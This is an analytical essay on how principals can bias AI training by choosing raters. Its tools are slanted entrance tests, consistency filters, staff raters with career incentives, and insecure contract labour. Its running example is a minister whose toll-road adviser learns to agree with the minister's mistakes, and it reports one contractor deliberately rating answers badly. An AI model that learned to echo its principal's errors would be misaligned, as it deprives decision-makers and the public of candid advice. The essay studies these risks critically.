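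Coyne therefore suggests separate rating processes for separate qualities. The minister's office could screen one group of raters for agreement about tone, and have people it had not screened for agreement judge whether the adviser's claims fit the evidence. If a single mark covers both, screening for tone also determines who judges the traffic forecast.

Screening raters for agreement is also more dangerous in the minister's case than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's researchers screened labelers for agreement with their own judgment, but the product mostly served other people, so a customer who was wrong about something did not help choose the labelers. The minister would be screening raters for agreement with the same judgment the system is meant to correct.

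Coyne uses "misattribution" to mean a public account of the rating process that does not match how it works. A developer might say that it deferred to independent experts, or to representatives of the public, when it had screened them for agreement with itself. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering" and suggests that "responsibility laundering" might be a better name, because blame for harm seems to pass to the raters while the developer keeps most of the control. Suppose the minister announces an independent panel, admits only people who accept the official forecast, and builds the road. When the tolls fail to cover the loan, the minister can say that the adviser supported the project and that forty independent people had trained it to be frank.

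The charge does not apply to OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, which states plainly whose preferences the model learned. But Coyne finds smaller inconsistencies in both projects. OpenAI asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. That question belongs to the evidence role, although the rest of OpenAI's process was extension. Coyne also objects that Anthropic discussed hard cases with its workers in a Slack channel, which would make their judgments less independent. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and let workers report problems, which weakens this example.

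### A twenty-item entrance test

A few badly keyed questions can change a panel more than one might expect. Suppose the minister's office gives every applicant a test of 20 gold questions with a pass mark of 17. Fifteen are ordinary, such as choosing between a correct sum and a wrong one, and every applicant has a 95% chance of getting each one right. The other five are mixed pairs in which the evidence contradicts the minister, and the key marks the agreeing answer as correct. As before, candid raters choose the agreeing answer 30% of the time and deferential raters 90%.

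A candid applicant who gets all fifteen ordinary questions right still needs two of the other five, and has a 47% chance of getting them. After one slip on the ordinary questions, the applicant needs three, and the chance falls to 16%. Adding up all the ways to reach 17 gives

chance of passing = Σ P(k ordinary questions right) × P(at least 17 − k of the five match the key)

This comes to about 28% for a candid applicant and 97% for a deferential one.

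If 19 of 95 applicants (20%) are deferential, about 18 of them pass the screening, along with about 21 of the 76 candid applicants. The panel is then about 46% deferential, well above the one-third threshold at which training starts to make the adviser more agreeable. Most of the people the office rejected are competent, but it can truthfully say that they all scored below 85% on a standard test.

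The pass mark matters as much as the questions. The last column below uses the earlier assumptions of 40% starting agreement and a β of 5.

| Pass mark | Candid applicants who pass | Deferential applicants who pass | Deferential share of the panel | Adviser agrees after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 20% | 12% |
| 15 of 20 | 84% | 99.9% | 23% | 16% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% | 99% | 30% | 31% |
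| 17 of 20 | 28% | 97% | 46% | 76% |
| 18 of 20 | 9% | 87% | 72% | 99% |

Raising the pass mark from 15 to 18 would look like a commitment to quality, and on the ordinary questions it would be one. Here it turns a panel that would have corrected the adviser into one that makes it agree almost always. Real projects have used standards across this range. OpenAI's soft cutoff corresponds to 15 out of 20, Meta's 80% to 16, and the standard for accepting work on *BeaverTails* to 18, while Meta's 31-question test falls between 17 and 18. On a two-choice test with equal numbers of each answer, a kappa of 0.65 requires 17 correct answers out of 20 and a kappa of 0.75 requires 18. There is no evidence that any of those projects keyed questions to a powerful person's mistakes, but an office that did so would not need an unusual cutoff to get these results.

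With a pass mark of 17, about one-third of the panel would be deferential even if only 13% of applicants were.

The effect would reverse if the key counted the correcting answer as right on the same five questions. About 83% of candid applicants would then pass, but only 4% of deferential ones, leaving the panel about 1% deferential. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a loyal applicant who worked out which answers counted as right could answer candidly to get in and favour the minister afterwards. Dropping the five questions would leave the panel 20% deferential, since both groups do equally well on the rest.

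Repeating the test makes the panel more deferential. If raters have to pass a new version with the same slanted key before their contracts are renewed, and the office does not replace those who fail, about 75% of the raters who pass both tests are deferential. Retraining the raters who fail, as *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* did with its annotators, would keep more of them on the panel, but with a slanted key it would teach candid raters to prefer the agreeing answer.

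The calculation treats all candid applicants as alike, so those who pass do so by luck and go on to rate as candidly as before. In practice, those who passed would tend to be the ones most inclined to side with the minister, and some would learn from the test what the office wants. Both effects would make a real panel more deferential than calculated. But a test with one slanted question instead of five would do far less damage, and an office that wrote its questions without the minister's projects in mind might include no slanted questions.

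An official can also slant the key unintentionally by copying the forecast of 40,000 vehicles from the ministry's published plan.

### The principal's reasons for screening

A minister's office has good reasons not to accept every applicant, the most obvious being confidentiality. Raters of the toll-road answers might see unpublished traffic counts, bids from construction firms and the terms of a loan, and a leak could ruin a negotiation. The office can fairly reject someone who works for a bidder or has broken a confidentiality agreement, and it can check for both without asking what the applicant thinks of the road. But the people doing the vetting may see a known critic of the road as a security risk. If they reject the critic for that reason, they are screening for agreement, even if they use no gold questions.

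Competence is an even better reason to screen raters, because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, a panel of incompetent raters is easier to capture. Anthropic's experience suggests that lightly screened raters can miss falsehoods. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. The reward model trained on their choices did well on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with 86% correct, but its three most confident mistakes all involved honesty. Each time, it scored a thorough-sounding but misleading answer higher than one that admitted ignorance.

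An adviser trained on that sort of preference would be poor at telling a minister that nobody knows how many cars will come. So the office needs raters who can tell a sound forecast from a merely fluent one, and a test is a sensible way to find them. The test could use roads that opened years ago, where both the forecast and the actual traffic are on record. The correct answers would then come from traffic counts, and a minister's opinion of those roads would not affect anyone's score.

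The third reason is consistency. A reward model learns little from raters who interpret the same instruction differently, and OpenAI kept its team small partly so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time. But raters often disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. An office that treats every minority answer as careless would discard many honest judgments.

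Checking whether raters are consistent with themselves seems safer, because it requires no answer key. Ghafouri and colleagues checked this in two collections of human ratings, counting a rater as inconsistent when their scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In one collection, the typical rater was inconsistent on more than half of the similar pairs they had judged. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It would be reasonable to want fewer scores like these in the training data.

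Yet the more consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harmfulness than the less consistent half. That is why removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The raters' backgrounds and politics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so an office that checked only who had been removed would probably miss the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering makes the trained model any better.

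Their data concern harm, so they do not show which way such a filter would tilt a panel that judges candor. In the worked example, if a rater's marks on two equivalent mixed pairs are independent, a candid rater gives the same verdict both times with probability 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%. For a deferential rater it is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The deferential rater is more consistent because he nearly always sides with the minister, while the candid rater weighs the evidence each time and sometimes gets it wrong. Real candid raters would probably be more consistent than this, because they would judge the easy mixed pairs correctly every time. Still, if the office dismissed its least consistent raters and its checks included mixed pairs, it would tend to lose candid raters first.

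## What happens when the raters are the principal's own employees?

The minister's office could avoid recruitment and entrance tests by having people it already employs do the rating. Officials in a transport ministry have usually passed background checks, know the subject and can start the same week. But they rely on the office for appraisals, postings and promotion. Economists modeled this kind of relationship long before anyone rated AI answers, and explained how honest, capable employees can end up reporting a superior's opinion back to them. Nobody has published a test of those models on employees who rate an AI adviser.

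### Why principals use their own staff

One attraction of using employees as raters is secrecy, which matters to AI companies as much as to ministries. Meta had to freeze some of its AI data work after a breach put training secrets at risk, according to *'It's literally the gulag'*, a Next Web article about unrest at the company.

Another reason to use employees is their expertise. In 2026 Meta moved thousands of its own engineers into producing training data, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the choice in a leaked recording. According to NewsGhana's *Meta's New AI Unit Nears Revolt Over Forced Transfers*, he said that employees were far more capable than contract workers. LatestLY's *Meta Layoffs* quotes him as expecting "a very big advantage" if the plan worked, though he called it a hypothesis. To improve a model on hard coding tasks, a company needs new problems that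 the current model can't solve and that haven't appeared online, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026), and few people outside a large software company can write them in bulk.

Staff are also quicker to deploy and easier to direct than agency raters. An employer can reassign them by email and change their instructions the same afternoon, without renegotiating a contract.

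Developers publish so little about their raters that it is hard to say how many companies use their own employees. Besides Meta, xAI has employed tutors directly. Ordinary employees may also become raters without the title. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in a memo that AI agents would do most of the work while employees "direct, review and help them improve". The memo, quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, accompanied a program that records employees' clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional snapshots of their screens. Meta told employees that it would not use these recordings in performance reviews. But if a company trains an adviser on its employees' corrections, everyone who corrects it is a rater, and all of those raters answer to the company's leaders.

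### How a boss who wants the truth creates yes men

In Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), workers conform even if the boss, unlike the minister in the toll-road example, doesn't like agreement. They conform because the firm has to give them a reason to work hard and can judge their work only subjectively.

The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in the blog post *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to know some number, such as the traffic on a future road. An employee can estimate it, and more effort makes the estimate more accurate. The boss has a rougher estimate, and nobody will learn the true number in time to judge the employee by it. The boss can therefore tell careful work from a lazy guess only by comparing the employee's report with the boss's own estimate, and paying more when the two are close. This works as long as the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks.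 Once the employee can find out, they earn more by leaning towards the boss's view than by reporting honestly.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how far the report moves. An official estimates 25,000 vehicles a day, with a typical error of 3,000. The official's manager has an estimate with a typical error of 6,000, and the official has picked up from meetings that it is about 40,000, give or take 2,000. Suppose that the errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, that neither person has other information, and that pay falls with the square of the distance between the report and the manager's estimate. The official then earns most by reporting

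(1 − k) × own estimate + k × guess at the manager's estimate

with k = (a + m) / (a + m + g)

Here a, m and g are the squares of the official's typical error, the manager's typical error, and the typical error in the official's guess about the manager. With errors measured in thousands of vehicles, the squares are 9, 36 and 4, so k is 45/49, or 92%, and the official reports about 38,800.

Some movement towards the manager's opinion is reasonable, because that opinion is itself evidence about the traffic. An official who cared only about accuracy would use k = a / (a + m + g), which is 18%, and report about 27,800. The other 11,000 vehicles of the shift come only from conformity. The difference between the two weights is m / (a + m + g), so it grows with the manager's own error. If the manager were never wrong, the difference would be zero, because matching the manager's opinion would be the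 same as being accurate.

The same pay scheme also removes most of the reason to study the traffic. Halving the error in the official's own estimate, from 6,000 to 3,000, would reduce the expected penalty by more than a third if the official knew nothing of the manager's view. If the official already has the guess of 40,000, it reduces the penalty by only 3%, and because that penalty is already small, the absolute reduction is less than a two-hundredth as large. An official who knows the manager's view therefore does better by learning more about that view than by studying the traffic.

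### A rater whose manager reviews the marks

A rater reports a choice between two answers instead of a number, but the incentive is the same. Suppose a manager in the minister's office reviews one mark in ten, and a mark that the manager disagrees with costs the rater €200 through a worse appraisal. The expected gain from marking the agreeing answer as better is

share of marks reviewed × (chance the manager prefers it − chance the manager prefers the correction) × cost of a mismatch

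If the rater is 90% sure that the manager prefers the agreeing answer, this comes to 0.1 × 0.8 × €200, or €16 a pair. A rater with no idea what the manager thinks loses nothing by following the evidence.

A principal can't easily hide their view from employees who rate an AI adviser's answers. In Prendergast's setting, a careful boss might keep quiet until the report is in. But the toll-road prompt states that the minister expects 40,000 vehicles, and one of the two answers repeats that figure, so anyone who reads a mixed pair can usually tell which answer the minister would like.

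Hanson notes that a boss with several employees can also reward each for agreeing with the others. Rating projects do something similar when they score raters on agreement with their colleagues. If every official in the ministry knows the minister's view, the easiest way for each to predict colleagues' ratings is to assume they will match that view.

Employees are likely to defer more on some subjects than others, because they know which projects matter to the minister. Suppose all forty raters are officials, and the minister's favourite projects make up a fifth of the mixed pairs. The officials mark those pairs like the deferential raters in the earlier arithmetic, and they mark the rest like the candid ones. Overall they choose the agreeing answer 42% of the time, the same rate as the earlier panel with eight deferential raters.

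The result is quite different if the reward model can tell the minister's favourite projects from other subjects. With the earlier starting rate of 40% and a β of 5, the adviser would agree with the minister's mistakes more than 99.9% of the time on favourite projects and 1% of the time on other subjects. Its average rate of agreement with mistakes would fall from 40% to 21%. An official who checked only the average would report a success, although the adviser would have stopped contradicting the minister on the decisions with the most at stake for the minister.

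### Can better contracts keep employees honest?

Prendergast argues that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. For the minister's panel, this would mean a fixed salary and no link between marks and appraisals. Prendergast also expects conformity to make decision-making more centralised. This makes sense because a boss who hears only their own opinion back gains little by delegating.

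Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm need not choose between effort and honesty, because a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make a worker both put in the effort and report truthfully. To illustrate roughly with the numerical example above, the manager could ask the official for two figures, the official's own estimate and what the official believes the manager thinks, and then combine them with the formula. The official would gain nothing by misstating either, and the manager would learn that the official's own estimate was 25,000.

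Incentive pay does not always corrupt reports, because a contract can be designed to reward honest ones. Such contracts help much less with capture, because someone has to want honest reports enough to design the contract, and a principal who wants agreement has no reason to. On ordinary rating forms, raters are also asked only which answer is better, so their responses mix their own judgment with their guess about what the boss prefers.

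Promotion can have the same effect as a bonus. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model employees who compete for promotion while making investment decisions. The employees become yes men when the supervisor has a strong prior opinion and little information arrives afterwards. The toll road meets both conditions, because the minister is committed to it and the actual traffic will be known only after it opens, when the office has already settled several rounds of promotions. Nyman and Cummins find that the firm may respond by increasing the prize, whereas the firm in Prendergast's model may drop incentive pay altogether. Even within economic theory, the advice for an honest employer depends on how employees compete.

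Hanson's own objection is that real bosses with yes men don't behave as the model recommends. They announce their opinions and let subordinates confer, although this ruins the subordinates' incentive to find anything out. Hanson suggests that bosses may want to display dominance, or that most of them have bosses too, who will think less of a manager whose staff disagree with his or her views. Such a manager gains by appearing to invite dissent while quietly suppressing it. Hanson offers no data for this. If it is right, a minister who answers to a prime minister and to lenders might value a staff panel mainly as proof of having asked for frank advice.

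### Why would a principal accept worse advice?

A minister who fills the panel with compliant staff gets a worse adviser, which seems self-defeating. Dictators who appoint mediocre ministers present a similar puzzle, and *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains it by the risk of betrayal. A ruler needs a vizier, or chief minister, who can judge threats. But a vizier who judges threats well can also tell which plot against the ruler is likely to succeed, and join it. A less competent vizier is worse at telling this and therefore safer to employ. Weak and vulnerable rulers have the most to fear from a plot, so they give up the most competence in exchange for loyalty.

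The minister risks a leak rather than a coup, because an expert official who knows that the road will not earn enough to repay its loan also knows which document would do the most damage in a newspaper. Suppose the minister values the better advice from expert raters at 4 points on a private scale, and puts the chance of a damaging leak at 10% with experts and 2% with loyalists. Loyalists are then the better choice for the minister if the harm from a leak would exceed 4 / 0.08, or 50 points. The minister may well honestly value better advice at only 4 points, because if the road fails, taxpayers will repay the loan, probably after the minister has left office.

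Egorov and Sonin later modelled how this can get worse over time. Repression reduces the threat to a ruler but makes losing power worse, so the ruler cares more about loyalty and less about competence. Better-informed subordinates then have no chance to stop a disastrous decision. A democratic minister can't repress rivals, but each public defence of the 40,000 figure would make it more embarrassing to abandon, and so make a candid panel less attractive.

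Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, links the trade-off to subordinates' other prospects, because someone who would struggle to find an equally good position elsewhere has more reason to keep the ruler in place. In the minister's office, that would favour an official who has spent a whole career serving this minister over an engineer whom any consultancy would hire.

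Choosing raters for loyalty over competence weakens a panel in two ways, because the loyal raters defer to the principal and the others are worse at spotting errors. If eight raters on a panel of forty were deferential and the thirty-two candid ones chose the answer that agrees with the principal 45% of the time instead of 30%, the panel would favor that answer about as often as it would with sixteen deferential raters and candid ones who chose it 30% of the time.

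These are simple models of autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the vizier paper a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. The paper still shows that a principal can knowingly choose worse advice without being vain or foolish.

### What employees keep from their bosses

Interviews with employees suggest that withholding bad news is common. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. Ryan and Oestreich interviewed 260 people in 22 American organisations for the book *Driving Fear Out of the Workplace* (1991), and 70% said they hesitated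 to speak up because they feared repercussions.

The fear has some basis. In a 2011 online survey of 302 senior executives at US companies with more than 1,000 employees, 84% said favouritism existed at their company, and 23% admitted they had practised it.

None of these figures can replace the 90% in the toll-road arithmetic. They are self-reported, and someone who stayed silent "at least once" in a career may have spoken up nearly every other time. Rating also differs from raising a concern because the rater doesn't have to start the conversation. Someone who would never dispute a forecast in the minister's office might still tick a box against it. On the other hand, a rater who has to choose between two answers can't stay silent, and for an anxious employee, choosing the one that agrees with the minister is probably the closest to staying silent.

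An official may also have spent years working on the road. If a candid adviser persuades the minister to cancel it, the official loses the project and perhaps the credit for good work on it. An employer who wanted early warnings would have to reward the people who gave them, including those who warned against their own projects.

### Meta's Applied AI unit

Meta's Applied AI unit is the largest known case of a company turning its own staff into producers of training data. Meta created the unit in March 2026 to support its Superintelligence Labs and moved in about 6,500 engineers and product managers. The State of AI reports that most learned of this from an unexpected email and had to choose between joining the unit and leaving the company. The transferred staff began calling themselves draftees. In May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, so anyone who refused would have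 been looking for work alongside thousands of former colleagues.

They mainly wrote coding puzzles and software problems for training and testing models. According to Financial Express' *Meta's AI overhaul sparks frustration, employees call work 'soul-crushing' and 'repetitive'*, employees told WIRED that the work was repetitive and that they had little contact with colleagues, and one said that most people found it "soul-crushing". Some supervisors reportedly managed as many as 50 people. The Next Web cites the software writer Gergely Orosz, who described the unit's work more broadly as data labelling and human feedback, and estimated that one in five or six Meta engineers might be labelling full time.

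In June an employee interrupted a livestreamed meeting, open to thousands of staff, to insult a senior AI executive. More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the program that recorded their clicks and keystrokes, and Meta had begun to let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time. Zuckerberg then conceded in a memo that the changes had caused distress and that the company had made mistakes. Bosworth admitted that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of explaining the unit to the people it had moved there. By 25 June Meta had reversed the policy and told staff, in a memo first reported by Business Insider, that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to take part.

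The episode is good evidence of dependence, because a company could assign thousands of skilled people to train its models within months and make their jobs conditional on accepting. But Zuckerberg's opinions had little bearing on what counted as good work, since a coding problem either defeats the model or doesn't, and a program can usually check the solution. None of the reports describe Meta asking employees to favour answers that agreed with its leaders, so the episode is not evidence of deference. Testing for deference would require mixed pairs about the company's own plans, such as one answer predicting that the draft would produce better models and another predicting that it would fail.

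Another episode at Meta comes closer to Prendergast's mechanism. Engineers learned that performance reviews would consider how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they used. They began using tokens for the sake of it, and staff used 60.2 trillion in 30 days, according to figures from The Information that The Next Web repeats. The engineers were responding to a number instead of a boss's opinion, but they worked out what the company would reward and supplied it, whether or not it was useful.

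### Are employees franker than outsiders?

There is a reasonable case that employees make good raters. A commenter on Hanson's post, who had worked in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable, doubted that yes men were a widespread problem and guessed that engineers especially like to look cleverer than their bosses. Meta's engineers were hardly timid. Employees also know the subject, and those who built a product may care more about its faults than a stranger paid to compare answers.

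Knowledge alone could make up for a good deal of deference. The earlier panel of outsiders, a fifth of them deferential, chose the agreeing answer 42% of the time. If officials who know about roads choose it only 10% of the time when candid, a staff panel would also reach 42% with two-fifths of its members deferential. The minister could therefore replace the outsiders with a staff panel that has twice the share of deferential raters, and the agreeing answer would be chosen no more often.

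That comparison holds only if deference is spread evenly over subjects. If officials defer mainly on the minister's favourite projects, the minister loses their knowledge of traffic when it is most needed. Caring about the product doesn't reliably help either. An engineer at an AI company who cares about the product wants customers to get accurate answers, but many officials in a transport ministry see the road as their product, not the AI's advice.

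The protests at Meta also concerned the employees' own working conditions, which differs from telling a superior that a forecast is wrong. Many of the critics spoke anonymously or signed a petition with more than a thousand others, whereas a rater usually marks alone under an identifier that a manager can look up. Meta's engineers had other job prospects, and Orosz reported a surge in the number signing up for interview-preparation services after May. A traffic modeller whose only likely employer is the ministry would find it harder to speak out.

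Employees are therefore more likely to be frank when they rate a general product on subjects where their leaders have no known opinion. For the toll road, the best raters might be traffic engineers at a statistics office that does not report to the minister. They would know the traffic counts as well as the ministry's staff do, and their promotions would not depend on the road.

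## How do pay and job insecurity affect what contract raters report?

A minister's office that doesn't want its own staff to rate the adviser can hire outsiders through an agency. Contract raters have no career in the ministry and have never sat in a meeting about the toll road. But they can lose the work from one week to the next, and their income may depend on giving the marks somebody expects. Whether they defer depends largely on whether they can tell what the principal wants. The best evidence that payment distorts reports comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effect on their reports. Nobody has published a similar experiment on people who rate AI.

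### From the developer to the rater

Developers often buy ratings from vendors, which find and pay the raters. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a 2026 investigation for the Dutch research centre SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 vendors supplying human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, which typically employ or contract workers. Others are online platforms that treat raters as independent contractors and pay them for each task the client approves. Some vendors also use staffing firms. GlobalLogic, whose workers rate answers for Google, hires some of them through at least seven.

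Vendors depend on their clients much as raters depend on vendors. Silva found that one client can bring in between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. When Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen in 2024, it accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue. Such a vendor will want to deliver marks that the client accepts, so the minister's office would never have to speak to a rater. It could send back a batch containing too many votes for answers like B and leave the vendor to work out which raters to drop.

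The vendor can steer raters by hiding gold questions in the ordinary work and keeping a running score, or by paying a bonus for agreement with the answer key or with other raters. It can also send more tasks to people with high scores, or close a rater's account. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), the co-founder of a Nairobi advocacy group explains that accuracy scores and automated task allocation directly affect workers' income and whether they keep their jobs. The vendor can effectively dismiss a rater by withholding tasks, without announcing it. According to AFP, data labellers in Kenya say that the platform Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them.

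### What is the expected answer worth?

Suppose a contract rater thinks that B, the correcting answer in the toll-road pair, is better. The rater knows that some items are gold questions but not which ones. The expected gain from choosing A instead follows the earlier formula for an official whose manager reviews the marks, with the share of gold questions replacing the share reviewed and the answer key replacing the manager's opinion. A mismatch can cost a contractor more than it would cost the official, because a few mismatches may end the whole job. The cost of each is the lost bonus plus the added risk of removal times the income the rater would lose if removed.

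The pay and hours in this example are typical of American data workers, and the other numbers are invented. The rater earns $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or $435. One item in twenty is a gold question. Each miss costs the rater a $1 bonus and raises the chance of removal by two percentage points. A removed rater would need eight weeks to find similar work, losing $3,480, so the expected cost of a miss is $1 + 0.02 × $3,480, or $70.60. If the rater is 80% sure that the answer key favours A, choosing A instead of B saves an expected 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) × $70.60, or $2.12. That is more than the $1.25 the rater earns for the five minutes spent judging the pair.

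| Rater's situation | Expected gain from choosing A |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks to find similar work, 80% sure the key favours A | $2.12 |
| The same, but one week to find similar work | $0.29 |
| Eight weeks, no idea what the key favours | $0 |
| Eight weeks, 80% sure the key favours B | −$2.12 |
| 80% sure the key favours A, but the project ends in two weeks anyway | $0.55 |
| 80% sure the key favours A, and 26 weeks without other work | $6.82 |

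Most people would give up a little money to report what they think. Suppose this rater values an honest mark at 50 cents. If finding new work would take them eight weeks, they will choose A once they are 57% sure that the key favours A. If it would take only one week, they will choose B even if they are certain that the key favours A, because conforming could gain them at most 48.5 cents.

Job insecurity doesn't by itself favour the minister. When raters trust the key to follow the evidence, the threat of removal gives them a reason to get the traffic right, as the negative figure in the table shows. A pay rule is dangerous because it applies to every rater at once. The earlier arithmetic required fourteen reliably deferential raters out of forty. But the panel would choose the agreeing answer half the time if all forty gave the expected answer on just two mixed pairs in seven, regardless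 of their own views, and were candid on the rest.

The calculation also depends on what raters believe about the key. Those beliefs may be wrong, especially if the vendor removes people without explanation and the remaining raters have to guess why.

### Low pay, waiting and unclear scores

The pay and hours in the example come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity published in September 2025. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them at length. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

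About two-thirds of the workers also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for this time. The median worker had been with their current employer for one year. A score that affects these workers' access to tasks also affects their ability to pay rent.

The study lists loss of access to work among workers' financial problems, and unclear evaluation metrics among the signs that they lack control over their work. Unclear metrics could make raters more or less candid. A rater who has no idea how the vendor calculates a score has nothing to conform to, as in the $0 row of the table. But a rater who is anxious about the score will look for clues, such as the minister's forecast in the toll-road prompt.

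People with grievances may have been more likely to answer the survey, because the union tested it on its own members and then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks. The percentages for these 160 people may therefore not hold for American raters in general. The study also did not measure whether any of them had changed a rating to suit a client.

Low pay and time limits can weaken a panel even when nobody conforms. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Suppose a rater paid by the task gets five minutes' pay for the toll-road pair, and checking the ministry's traffic counts takes another fifteen minutes. Checking the counts cuts the rater's pay from $15 an hour to $3.75. A rater who skips the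 check will probably choose whichever answer reads better.

In December 2024, Google told GlobalLogic's contractors not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. Until then, they could skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes the new guidance, which TechCrunch saw. Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't. One contractor replied that they had thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to somebody better.

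Google answered that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. That is a fair defence if the developer keeps the notes and the partial ratings separate from judgments of accuracy. If it combines them all into one score, the panel gains honest raters who are nearly guessing, and a few deferential raters can then be enough to decide the panel's result.

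Higher pay does not remove the dependence. Some platforms now offer lawyers, bankers and programmers $150 an hour or more to train models, but these workers are also expendable, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). At that rate, with the other figures unchanged, choosing the expected answer would be worth about $21 a pair, because the rater would have ten times as much income to lose. Good pay makes raters care more about their score, but whether that helps depends on who writes the answer key.

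### What happens when a client ends the work

In April 2026 the Dublin firm Covalen, which moderates content and labels data for Meta, proposed to make about 700 of its roughly 2,000 workers redundant. It had already cut more than 300 jobs that year, according to The Irish Times' *Meta contractor Covalen plans to make 700 workers redundant at Dublin operation* (2026). About 500 of those affected were data annotators. Infobae's *Meta elimina más de 700 empleos asociados al entrenamiento de modelos* (2026), drawing on a WIRED report, says one team learned of the cuts in a short video call with no time for questions. Some annotators felt they had been training the AI that would replace them.

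About 400 of the workers stood to get no redundancy pay, because they had served less than the two years that Irish law requires. They also faced a Meta policy that bars people who leave one of its contractors from joining another for six months. The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) reports their union's claim that workers had job offers withdrawn because of the policy. Industry sources said that such rules are standard and that contractors can still hire these people for other clients' projects, but the union said that much of the available work was Meta's. Eurofound (2026) records that union members held a one-day strike over redundancy payments in May.

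A six-month bar makes removal cost a rater much more. In the table, a rater who could find no other work for 26 weeks would gain $6.82 by choosing the expected answer, more than three times as much as one who needed eight weeks. Most people would find other work sooner, but perhaps not in the same trade.

However, the redundancies are poor evidence of deference. Insecurity produces deference when raters think that their own marks affect who stays, but Covalen cut these jobs as Meta reduced its reliance on outside suppliers, and nothing suggests that anyone could have saved a job by giving different marks. Raters who expect to lose their work whatever they report have less reason to conform, which is why the gain in the table falls to $0.55 for someone whose project is about to end.

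Some workers think they can lose their jobs for complaining. In 2025 GlobalLogic let go more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. The official explanation was a ramp-down, but many of the workers blamed their complaints about pay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Two filed claims with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes. Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions.

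In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended its contract. Two months earlier, a Swedish newspaper had revealed how Meta's camera glasses captured intimate footage. One Sama worker told Arends that the task queues emptied around midnight on the day the story came out, and that a search for the leaker began afterwards. This is a single anonymous account, and neither company responded to Arends's questions. Still, a rater who had seen colleagues lose their tasks after a leak might hesitate to displease the same client in other ways.

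If a client asked for deferential marks, contract raters would also find it hard to tell anyone. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, found that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harms or seeking a remedy.

### Shortcuts and sabotage

People who find the work dull and insecure may stop judging the answers. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. Two said that vendors had removed people for using AI to do their tasks, and one of the three had lost work that way. One called this practically the only offence that gets a contractor removed at once. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the three, confirmed that it immediately removes anyone it finds doing this.

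The ban makes sense for a panel meant to reward candor. A contractor who pastes the toll-road pair into a chatbot and copies its verdict adds no human judgment, and chatbots themselves tend to agree with users. Yet the way vendors enforce the ban could add to the guesswork described above. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, because an explanation would help cheats hide. Reviewers must also judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. These rules are sensible for catching cheats, but they would also make it easier for a vendor to hide that it had removed raters for inconvenient marks. One contractor's apparent termination letter mentioned only problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

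A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about rating answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Cox does not report that anyone removed this person. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* also quotes the contractor as saying "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

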